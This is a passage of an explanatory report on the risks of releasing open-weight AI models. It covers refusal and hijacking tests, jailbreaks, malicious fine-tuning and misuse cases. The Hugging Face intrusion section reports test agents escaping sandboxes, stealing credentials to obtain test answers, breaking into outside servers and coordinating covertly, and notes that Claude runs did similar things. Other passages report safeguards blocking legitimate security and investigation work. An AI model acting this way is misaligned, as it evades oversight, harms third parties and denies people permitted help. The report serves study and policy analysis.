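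The Next Web reports that in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, GLM-5.2 refused no offensive hacking tasks and no biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 did worse here than in CAISI's first test, probably because SaferAI set technical tasks like those in CAISI's second test, which GLM-5.2 also didn't refuse.

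GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models and gave more relevant detail, but it answered less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how detailed its answer was, but not whether the answer was right. The result is therefore evidence of weak refusals and provides little evidence of how much GLM-5.2 knows.

#### Agent hijacking

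The fourth test covered attacks on agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, for example by reading email and updating a calendar. An attacker can hide instructions in a message or document to try to make the agent follow them instead of the user's. CAISI built a simulated workplace with four malicious tasks and planted attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

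CAISI also used a program that kept generating new attacks and testing them on each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. This part of the test covered one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so the ranking might differ for other tasks or delivery methods.

Resistance to hijacking is more useful than refusals in an open-weight model because it protects the person running the model, who therefore has no reason to remove it. Publishing the weights still helps attackers somewhat, since they can practise on a private copy unnoticed.

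#### Why the misuse results are a lower bound

CAISI measured how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone. It did not test versions with the trained refusals removed. A person with the weights could get at least as much help as CAISI did, and probably more, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound.

Outsiders can usually interact with a closed model only through prompts, so a prompt-based test comes closer to measuring the whole risk than it does for an open model. GLM-5.2's good result on openly malicious requests is mainly reassuring about casual users, who don't modify the model. Its developer published no safeguard results for comparison.

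### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, as a capable attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. A test of the released version would have shown only how it behaved before anyone tampered with it.

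For biology, they trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered models with OpenAI's closed o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both subjects. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the capability level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but on most tests at least one existing model came close to it. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

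The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a large computing budget. Few criminals have all of these, so the test was much more demanding than trying jailbreaks on the finished model. But the attacker had only the methods that OpenAI's researchers knew in 2025 and thought to try. Someone can combine the same weights with better search tools or agent software years later, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights if the test's result no longer holds. OpenAI also had an interest in releasing the model it was judging, although outside experts reviewed its approach.

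The comparison with other open-weight models tests marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding on a single release, because withholding gpt-oss would not have made DeepSeek's models unavailable. It works less well as a rule for all developers, since each could release a model slightly more dangerous than the last and pass the test while the total risk keeps rising. The comparison with o3 partly guards against this, because its baseline does not depend on what competitors have released.

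### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it. Developers can instead try to prevent a model from learning that knowledge by removing text about dangerous subjects from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology as the dangerous subject.

Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and a design taken from EleutherAI's Pythia. Some were trained on an ordinary collection of text and others on filtered versions of it. A program first searched the text for words and phrases associated with biological threats, which was quick and took little computation. A small trained classifier could then decide which of the flagged documents to remove, so that harmless biology papers were less likely to be removed too. Filtering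 added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did far worse than the ordinary one on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Because a model can sometimes guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the length or wording of the options, O'Brien and colleagues also used versions with fewer such clues. They saw no loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

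The more important test was whether someone could restore the missing knowledge with further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main stage of training, had typically failed within a few dozen steps. By the study's measure, filtering held up more than ten times as well as the existing methods in the comparison.

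This makes sense if the two approaches act on different things. Training a model to refuse leaves most of its knowledge intact, so a little more training can bring it back. A model trained without text on a subject has to learn it from scratch. That is still possible, and 300 million tokens is a small amount compared with the 550 billion on which these models were originally trained. The experiment shows only that filtering makes tampering harder.

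Filtering did not stop a model from answering questions when the relevant text was in its prompt, and an open-weight model connected to a search engine could find such text itself. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences. One of the protections they added after training helped against supplied text, but none of their combinations withstood supplied text and further training together.

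It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger models, which may be able to work out more of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology, because the knowledge needed to attack a program overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write or repair one. Removing all of it might leave a model poor at programming, which is one of the main uses of open-weight models.

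### Kimi K3

By 2026 open-weight models were much better at hacking than gpt-oss had been. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 was much less capable than the leading closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attacks or from attacking a simulated company network.

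As in CAISI's own capability tests, the closed models ran without their outer safeguards, so the assessment can't show how much help an ordinary customer would have got from the models.

UK AISI and CAISI also ran only some of their usual tests, because of how Moonshot hosted the model. This affects the finding on safeguards less than the estimate of ability. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and safeguards that allow this even once do little to prevent such attacks. AISI had met little resistance in its earlier tests either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code), but it complied when AISI tried again.

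### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments. It also planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

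A programme for verified users can restrict what Z.ai offers on its own service, but people who download the full model can avoid that restriction unless the developer has removed the sensitive abilities from the published weights.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks without human help, but that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

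Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the figures for ability. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second benchmark of 100 tasks, they succeeded 4% and 6% of the time. The first difference is too small to mean much. As percentages, the scores are 12.2 and 13.7, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023

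or 2.3 percentage points, against a difference of 1.5. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats all 410 attempts as independent, although ExploitBench has only 41 flaws and repeated attempts on one flaw tend to go the same way.

GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview but behind the best closed models of September, since Mythos Preview dated from April and several stronger models had come out after it. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, an AI security company, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

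#### Anthropic's interest and the outside responses

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so a finding that customers should worry about a free alternative is good for its business. The finding also supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. These interests are a reason to seek confirmation from people who do not sell a rival model.

Several organizations have tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues mention that CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier, ranking GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular's tests gave similar results.

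The comparison of safeguards depends more on trusting Anthropic, which chose the attacks and could have prepared Claude for simple ones beforehand. Those attacks failed on Claude, but stronger ones might succeed. The finding about GLM-5.3 is easier to believe on its own, because CAISI and SaferAI had already found large gaps in GLM-5.2's refusals, and anyone who has the weights can bypass the refusals anyway.

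People who responded to the report disagreed more about what to do than about the test results. A developer's blog post about the spread of hacking ability, *a year to fix security*, noted Anthropic's financial motive but agreed with the warning anyway. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose company has the same commercial interest, had given a similar warning in August about open-weight models with strong hacking skills.

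*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, noting that Kimi K3 had never gained full control of its target on ExploitBench. This was a reasonable point about open-weight models in July, but weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically for this work. Anthropic's 50 complete attacks have since made it out of date.

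Supporters of open models have interests of their own. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) presents the dispute as one between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who wants more American open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in the same article, supports open models on non-commercial grounds, saying they prevent control of the technology from being concentrated among a few people or organisations.

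### How closed models' safeguards fail

Closed models have more layers of protection, but people still get past them. The Next Web reported that FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, used hundreds of universal jailbreaks to get past the protections of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it. Together with GLM-5.2's moderate resistance to public jailbreaks in CAISI's tests, these results suggest that keeping the weights private does not by itself make a model hard to jailbreak. However, FAR.AI and CAISI used different attacks, so nobody can rank the models from these results.

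A filter that misses one harmful answer may still stop a longer operation. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a commentary on Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5, argues that careful wording might get one forbidden answer out of the model, while a 32-step network attack using up to 100 million tokens gives the filter far more chances to detect it. If a filter had an independent 10% chance of catching each step, an attacker would get through all 32 about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.034). Real steps are not independent, because a disguise that gets past the filter once may work every time. The argument also does not apply to harms that require only one good answer.

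The main advantage of a closed model is that its developer can repair it. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can change the filter or the model, and every user gets the change. Z.ai could publish a better-protected version of GLM-5.3, but people who wanted the old version would keep it.

Developers can repair closed models, but there is little public evidence on whether they find and fix faults fast enough to prevent serious harm. FAR.AI's count of jailbreaks does not show how long they lasted. A developer can begin a repair only after it learns of the problem, and an attacker with a working jailbreak has no reason to report it. Monitoring may reveal the jailbreak, but outsiders cannot see how often that happens.

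#### Legitimate work that safeguards block

Stricter safeguards also block legitimate requests. In penetration testing, security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of Fable 5's safeguards that such work involves the same actions as a real attack and differs in who is doing it and with what authority. A filter usually cannot verify either, so Anthropic expected Fable 5 to block penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, until Anthropic had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

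This drawback complicates SaferAI's result for Claude Opus 4.7. Refusing an entire hacking benchmark is good protection if most people who make such requests are criminals, but a serious obstacle if most are defenders, and we can't tell which from a refusal rate. A fair test would also measure how often each model refuses authorised work, but none of the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 described here reports that.

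Open-weight models give defenders an alternative. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 intrusion into its systems. The DeepLearning.AI opinion piece *when guardrails go wrong* treats this as a clear example of open models making defence easier. It is one case, and a trusted-access programme might have met the same need if it had already approved Hugging Face. But a defender under attack cannot wait for approval, and smaller organisations may never get it.

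Restricted access has helped defenders too. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. They accept that GLM-5.3 can also benefit defenders. Vonk writes that in one of their tests, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws, but a criminal with the same result would have had an attack ready to use.

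### From a test result to harm

A successful attack in a laboratory does not show that the model would succeed elsewhere. The simulated network that Kimi K3 completed had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its builders had deliberately included a path to the target, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. ExploitBench measures only one part of an attack, because it gives the model a known flaw.

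Misuse also requires someone who wants to do harm and who gains something from the model that they lacked before. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* suggests that a highly capable model adds most to an amateur's abilities and much less to those of a government that already employs hundreds of hacking experts. If so, the trained refusals in open-weight models may fail to stop some of the people who would gain most, since an amateur can download a version that someone else has altered to remove them. The same reasoning supports filters on hosted models, because amateurs are also the least able to run a very large model themselves.

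Defenders' speed matters as much as attackers' skill. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied in The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right about different organisations, since a large technology company may fix a flaw within days of an AI model finding it, while a hospital may run the vulnerable software for years after a fix is available.

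GLM-5.3's release provides a rough check on these predictions. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for American open models, wrote on 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and a model running on a private machine leaves its developer no record of what it did, so an attack could have involved GLM-5.3 without anyone being able to attribute it to the model.

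Lambert was less certain by the end of the month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the question after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". He thought the risks of AI in cybersecurity had started to materialise, but also saw signs that people were working hard to repair the flaws. Disclosing a flaw does not mean that anyone has used it in an attack, and defenders also need to find flaws to fix them.

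## Misuse and security incidents in deployed models

Most evidence of people using language models to do harm comes from companies that sell closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly describe the accounts they have banned and what the users were doing. Much less is known about misuse of open-weight models, because no company sees what people do with a model on their own machines.

### Cases involving closed models

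One of the best-supported cases is a scam aimed at people who had already lost money to scammers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as at least six law firms and as US law enforcement and offered to recover victims' money for a fee. The group used ChatGPT to translate messages, write advertisements and produce a fake bar association card. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not verify how much the victims lost. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings about the scam.

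Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In the most serious espionage case, a Russian-speaking group used Claude at nearly every stage of an operation against more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian. When security software began to detect the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. Microsoft had described part of the operation in July, so Anthropic is not the only source for the case.

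In a third case, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had breached at least 14. One of them lost about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions. For a month, the activist used only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. An API key identifies the account that pays for a request, so the attacks were mixed in with the customers' ordinary traffic.

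Anthropic finds most such accounts through automatic filters and its own investigators, but outsiders sometimes help. A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led the company to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

These cases show that criminals and spies use closed models, but not how much of the harm the models caused. Anthropic says none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique. The models mainly saved labour, which let one person attack many organisations at once.

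### Cases involving open-weight models

OpenAI learned of one large operation only because someone involved also used ChatGPT. The user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a wider effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models, especially Chinese models, that the operators ran on their own machines.

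OpenAI could ban the account, but it could not affect the local models. It found online activity that matched some of the tactics in the reports. If the user had not polished the reports in ChatGPT, OpenAI might never have known that local models were involved.

The second case comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. According to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open models for routine work and malware. The increase may have had other causes, and TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, because malware and messages seldom show which model produced them.

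### Why the two records cannot be compared

The number of public cases depends on more than the amount of misuse:

public cases = actual cases × share that someone detects × share of those that someone publishes

The public record lists more misuse cases for closed models than for open-weight ones, but it doesn't measure their relative danger, because nobody knows how often people misuse either kind or what share of cases becomes public. Suppose people misuse a closed model 1,000 times and 5% of the cases become public, while they misuse an open-weight model 5,000 times and 0.1% become public. The record would then contain 50 closed cases and five open ones, although people misused the open model five times as often. The record would be the same if people misused the open model only 200 times and 2.5% of those cases became public.

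Closed providers do not see all misuse of their models either. Some customers use services that keep no record of their requests, and others reach a model through resellers. A single conversation may also look harmless. For example, a Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating-app personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each exchange read like ordinary role-play, and Claude almost always stayed in character.

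The published cases of closed-model misuse are not a random sample either, since Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting those with enough detail to classify. The share they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

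Anthropic also reports finding only one case of misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, which involved distillation, and cites their stronger safeguards. But Fable 5 went on sale only on 9 June, so customers had it for less than a third of the period, and Mythos was never on general sale. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database do not supply the missing evidence, because they rely mainly on news reports.

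### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, a closed model caused harm without anyone misusing it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the outer filters. The models worked as agents in sandboxes (sealed test environments) and could install software only through an internal server.

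According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents began on 8 July to use flaws in that server to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and found passwords and access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

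The agents also cooperated in ways that OpenAI had not planned. Three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board. OpenAI's report describes agents sharing files and stolen credentials there.

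OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software server. OpenAI closed that route and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents found another route the next day.

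Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on 13 July and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) said in its public statement that its own security team had discovered the activity. But according to the technical report, OpenAI's alert came on 19 July and concerned different activity by its agents. Staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, after they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

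#### The investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company wanted AI agents to investigate the incident by analysing a log of more than 17,000 actions, including real attack commands. It first tried closed models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face later named the models as Claude Opus and Fable, in a passage quoted in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

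Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This let it finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

That advice suits companies with good hardware. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, according to Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026). Hugging Face used a quantized version that stores most weights in four bits, or half a byte. Even this version needs roughly 375 gigabytes of memory, nearly five times what an H100 has.

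#### What each side can take from the case

For supporters of open models, the case is strong evidence that closed models' safeguards can obstruct defenders when speed matters. It also shows that keeping weights private does not protect the public from a developer's own mistakes. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work, but Hugging Face had needed it during the investigation. Although Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

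Supporters of closed models can point out that OpenAI had turned the safeguards off. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, although outsiders cannot easily check this. If an open-weight model had the same ability, its users could remove the safeguards and deliberately do what OpenAI's agents did.

The case is weaker evidence that open models will give defenders the advantage, because GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack but not stop it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues in The Next Web that developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers move faster than defenders. The Russian group's self-repairing malware supports his point about speed, and so does Hugging Face's experience. Its monitoring system recognised the attack but failed to wake the staff on call, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's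 *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, a blog post drafted with Claude. But the Russian group used a closed model, so attackers' speed is a problem with both open and closed releases.

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real companies. Onyx Digital Intelligence reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. In one run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines before the site hosting it removed it. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic could find it because it had kept records of the runs.

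### Leaked and stolen models

A model stays closed only while its developer controls the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its first Llama model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not recover the files people already had. Mistral had a smaller leak in January 2024, when an employee of a customer with early access posted a quantized copy of one of Mistral's models.

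Both leaks came from people outside the developer who had received the weights legitimately. Companies that serve a model only through an API avoid this risk, but they still have to protect the weights from hackers and their own staff. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing weights, but did not claim it could stop a government programme that specifically targeted it.

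Outsiders have little direct evidence of how well the leading laboratories now protect their model weights. Some of the best comes from the July incident, and it is not reassuring. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a group of machines in its research environment and obtained tokens for the service that stores its passwords and keys. The agents were trying to pass a test, but someone trying to steal weights would want the same kind of access. OpenAI then moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

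Criminals are also trying to gain access to restricted models without stealing the weights. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and failed, but it stole API keys from at least one company that used Claude. Approved partners are another weak point. A US order took Fable 5 and Mythos offline in June. Goniomma, citing WIRED, links the order to officials' concerns about alleged Chinese ties at SK Telecom, a Korean company with approved access to Mythos.

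A stolen API key does less lasting damage than stolen weights because the provider can cancel the key once someone notices the theft, although one group of criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks. A developer cannot recall leaked weights any more than published ones, and it may not know who has a copy of the leaked ones.

### Responses after an incident

Closed providers most often respond to misuse by banning accounts, but determined users often return. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not sell it. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It banned the accounts and helped take down the networks behind them,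 but the platform's operator returned within days.

The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to models that refused less often. Before each new version went live, an automatic test checked that questions Claude would refuse went to another model. Anthropic's filter still worked on Claude, but it did not stop the scientists from getting help from other models.

A developer can also withdraw a closed model completely, as OpenAI did with its research model. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model's family, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. It could withdraw the model completely because it held every copy and only a few of its staff used it.

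Bans and withdrawal cannot stop the use of private copies of an open-weight model, but people can still repair the systems under attack, take down the attackers' websites, warn victims and prosecute offenders. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and contacted law enforcement. It would have needed to take these steps whichever model was responsible.

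Reporting misuse of an open-weight model can be difficult. Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that a Meta spokesperson declined to answer questions about how people might do so, but pointed to the company's protection tools and guide to responsible use. Developers can keep a model's weights private only until they release them. In the same article, Microsoft's Ram Shankar Siva Kumar says the company tests open models before release for the risks of people running them on their own machines.

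Bans and withdrawal add less protection when an attacker has other models to use. Lawfare describes an inexpert hacker who got extensive help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with very little resistance, and argues that Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, could now do the same work on the hacker's own computer. If so, banning that hacker from Claude and ChatGPT would achieve little. A ban is a greater obstacle to someone who needs an ability that no open-weight model yet has.

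## Arguments and laws on whether to release weights

Withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker can do the same damage with another one. Much of the debate over release is therefore about how much one more open-weight model would add to existing risks. People also disagree about how cautious to be when a release cannot be reversed, and about who should control powerful models.

### Marginal risk, applied to software flaws

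Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for estimating marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Describe the defences that would exist without them.
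4. Present evidence of what releasing the weights adds.
5. Judge how hard it is to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was. They also found that researchers who disagreed had often studied different steps and made different assumptions.

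There is more evidence now, at least on software flaws. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 can serve as an example, with the threat being a hypothetical criminal group with moderate skill that wants to break into companies through flaws in their software. Without open models, the group could search for flaws by hand, use older automated tools, buy attacks from other criminals or try to jailbreak a closed model. Defenders could use most of the same tools, pay outsiders to report flaws, install updates promptly and, in some cases, get early access to the strongest closed models.

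Compared with Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, the release of GLM-5.3 added little to criminals' ability to find software flaws but considerably more to their ability to exploit flaws they already knew about. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in source code. Kimi K3 scored 80.0%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. Both additions would be larger compared with a world that had no open models.

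Evidence from real attacks is more limited. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describe breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October in a report on Chinese AI models. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Neither account shows whether the attackers would have failed without these tools.

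Software owners can defend against the added risk by using GLM-5.3 to look for flaws and then fixing them. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects. But people still have to write and install the fixes. In July the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws in three days (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

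The estimate also assumes that the criminals have the roughly ten H100s needed to run the model at one byte per weight, or the money to rent them. It assumes they can remove the model's refusals, which the House committees say costs a few thousand dollars in computing, and that the benchmark results carry over to systems with defenders.

If these assumptions hold, the release of GLM-5.3 is most dangerous for organisations that are slow to install updates. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, and GLM-5.3 is much better than earlier open-weight models at exploiting a flaw once it is found. Nobody has measured how many extra break-ins this will cause.

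### How small additions accumulate

A series of releases can each have a small marginal risk and still add up to a large one. Let R₀ be the risk before any open-weight release and Rₖ the risk after the k-th. If each developer compares its model only with those already available, it measures Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁. Over n releases, these differences add up to

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

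Suppose developers accept any release that raises the risk by less than 5% over the previous one, and each release raises it by 3%. Every release is acceptable by this standard, but after 20 releases the risk is 81% higher than at the start (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81).

When a developer uses existing open-weight models as the baseline, as OpenAI did in part of its gpt-oss assessment, the baseline rises with every release. Kapoor and colleagues' framework avoids this problem if people follow it exactly, because its second and third steps describe a world without open models.

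However, a fixed baseline is not enough to decide what a single developer should do. If a competitor is going to publish an equally capable model in two months, a developer that withholds its own model prevents at most two months of added harm. Several developers can each correctly reason this way and release their models, although they could have prevented much more harm by agreeing to wait. This is a good argument for governments to set a limit on dangerous capabilities that applies to everyone. Total risk won't necessarily keep rising, though, since defences can also improve between releases.

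### What irreversibility justifies

A developer can open a closed model later, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is a reason to keep a model closed while the danger of releasing it is uncertain.

How long to wait depends on what the developer expects to learn. Suppose that release would bring benefits worth b a month but has a probability p of causing a net harm H. If a wait of t months would reveal the danger with probability q, then waiting is worthwhile when

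q × p × H > b × t

For example, if a model has a 2% chance of causing harm that would cancel 1,000 months of benefits, and waiting has a 50% chance of revealing that harm, then waiting is worthwhile for up to ten months. If nobody tests the model in that time, the chance of revealing the harm is close to zero and waiting only delays the benefits. The calculation also assumes that nobody else releases a similar model first.

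Keeping a model closed can have permanent effects too. Someone may steal the weights, and a few companies may gain power that is hard to take away. A patient who would have benefited from a medical tool built on the model cannot get the lost time back. The public gains little from the option to open a model later if its developer never uses it, as with GPT-3.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that some models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They ask what people hope to gain from open release and whether there are safer ways to get it. Independent researchers could evaluate a model through audits or special access. Developers could support beneficial uses by releasing a model in stages or working with selected partners. They could also spread control more widely by giving the public a say in important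 decisions or sharing their profits.

These alternatives work best for evaluation, since an auditor with deep access can study a closed model as thoroughly as an open one. They give outsiders less control, because a company can ignore the answers to a public consultation, and profit-sharing does not let anyone run the model after the company withdraws it.

### Three staged releases

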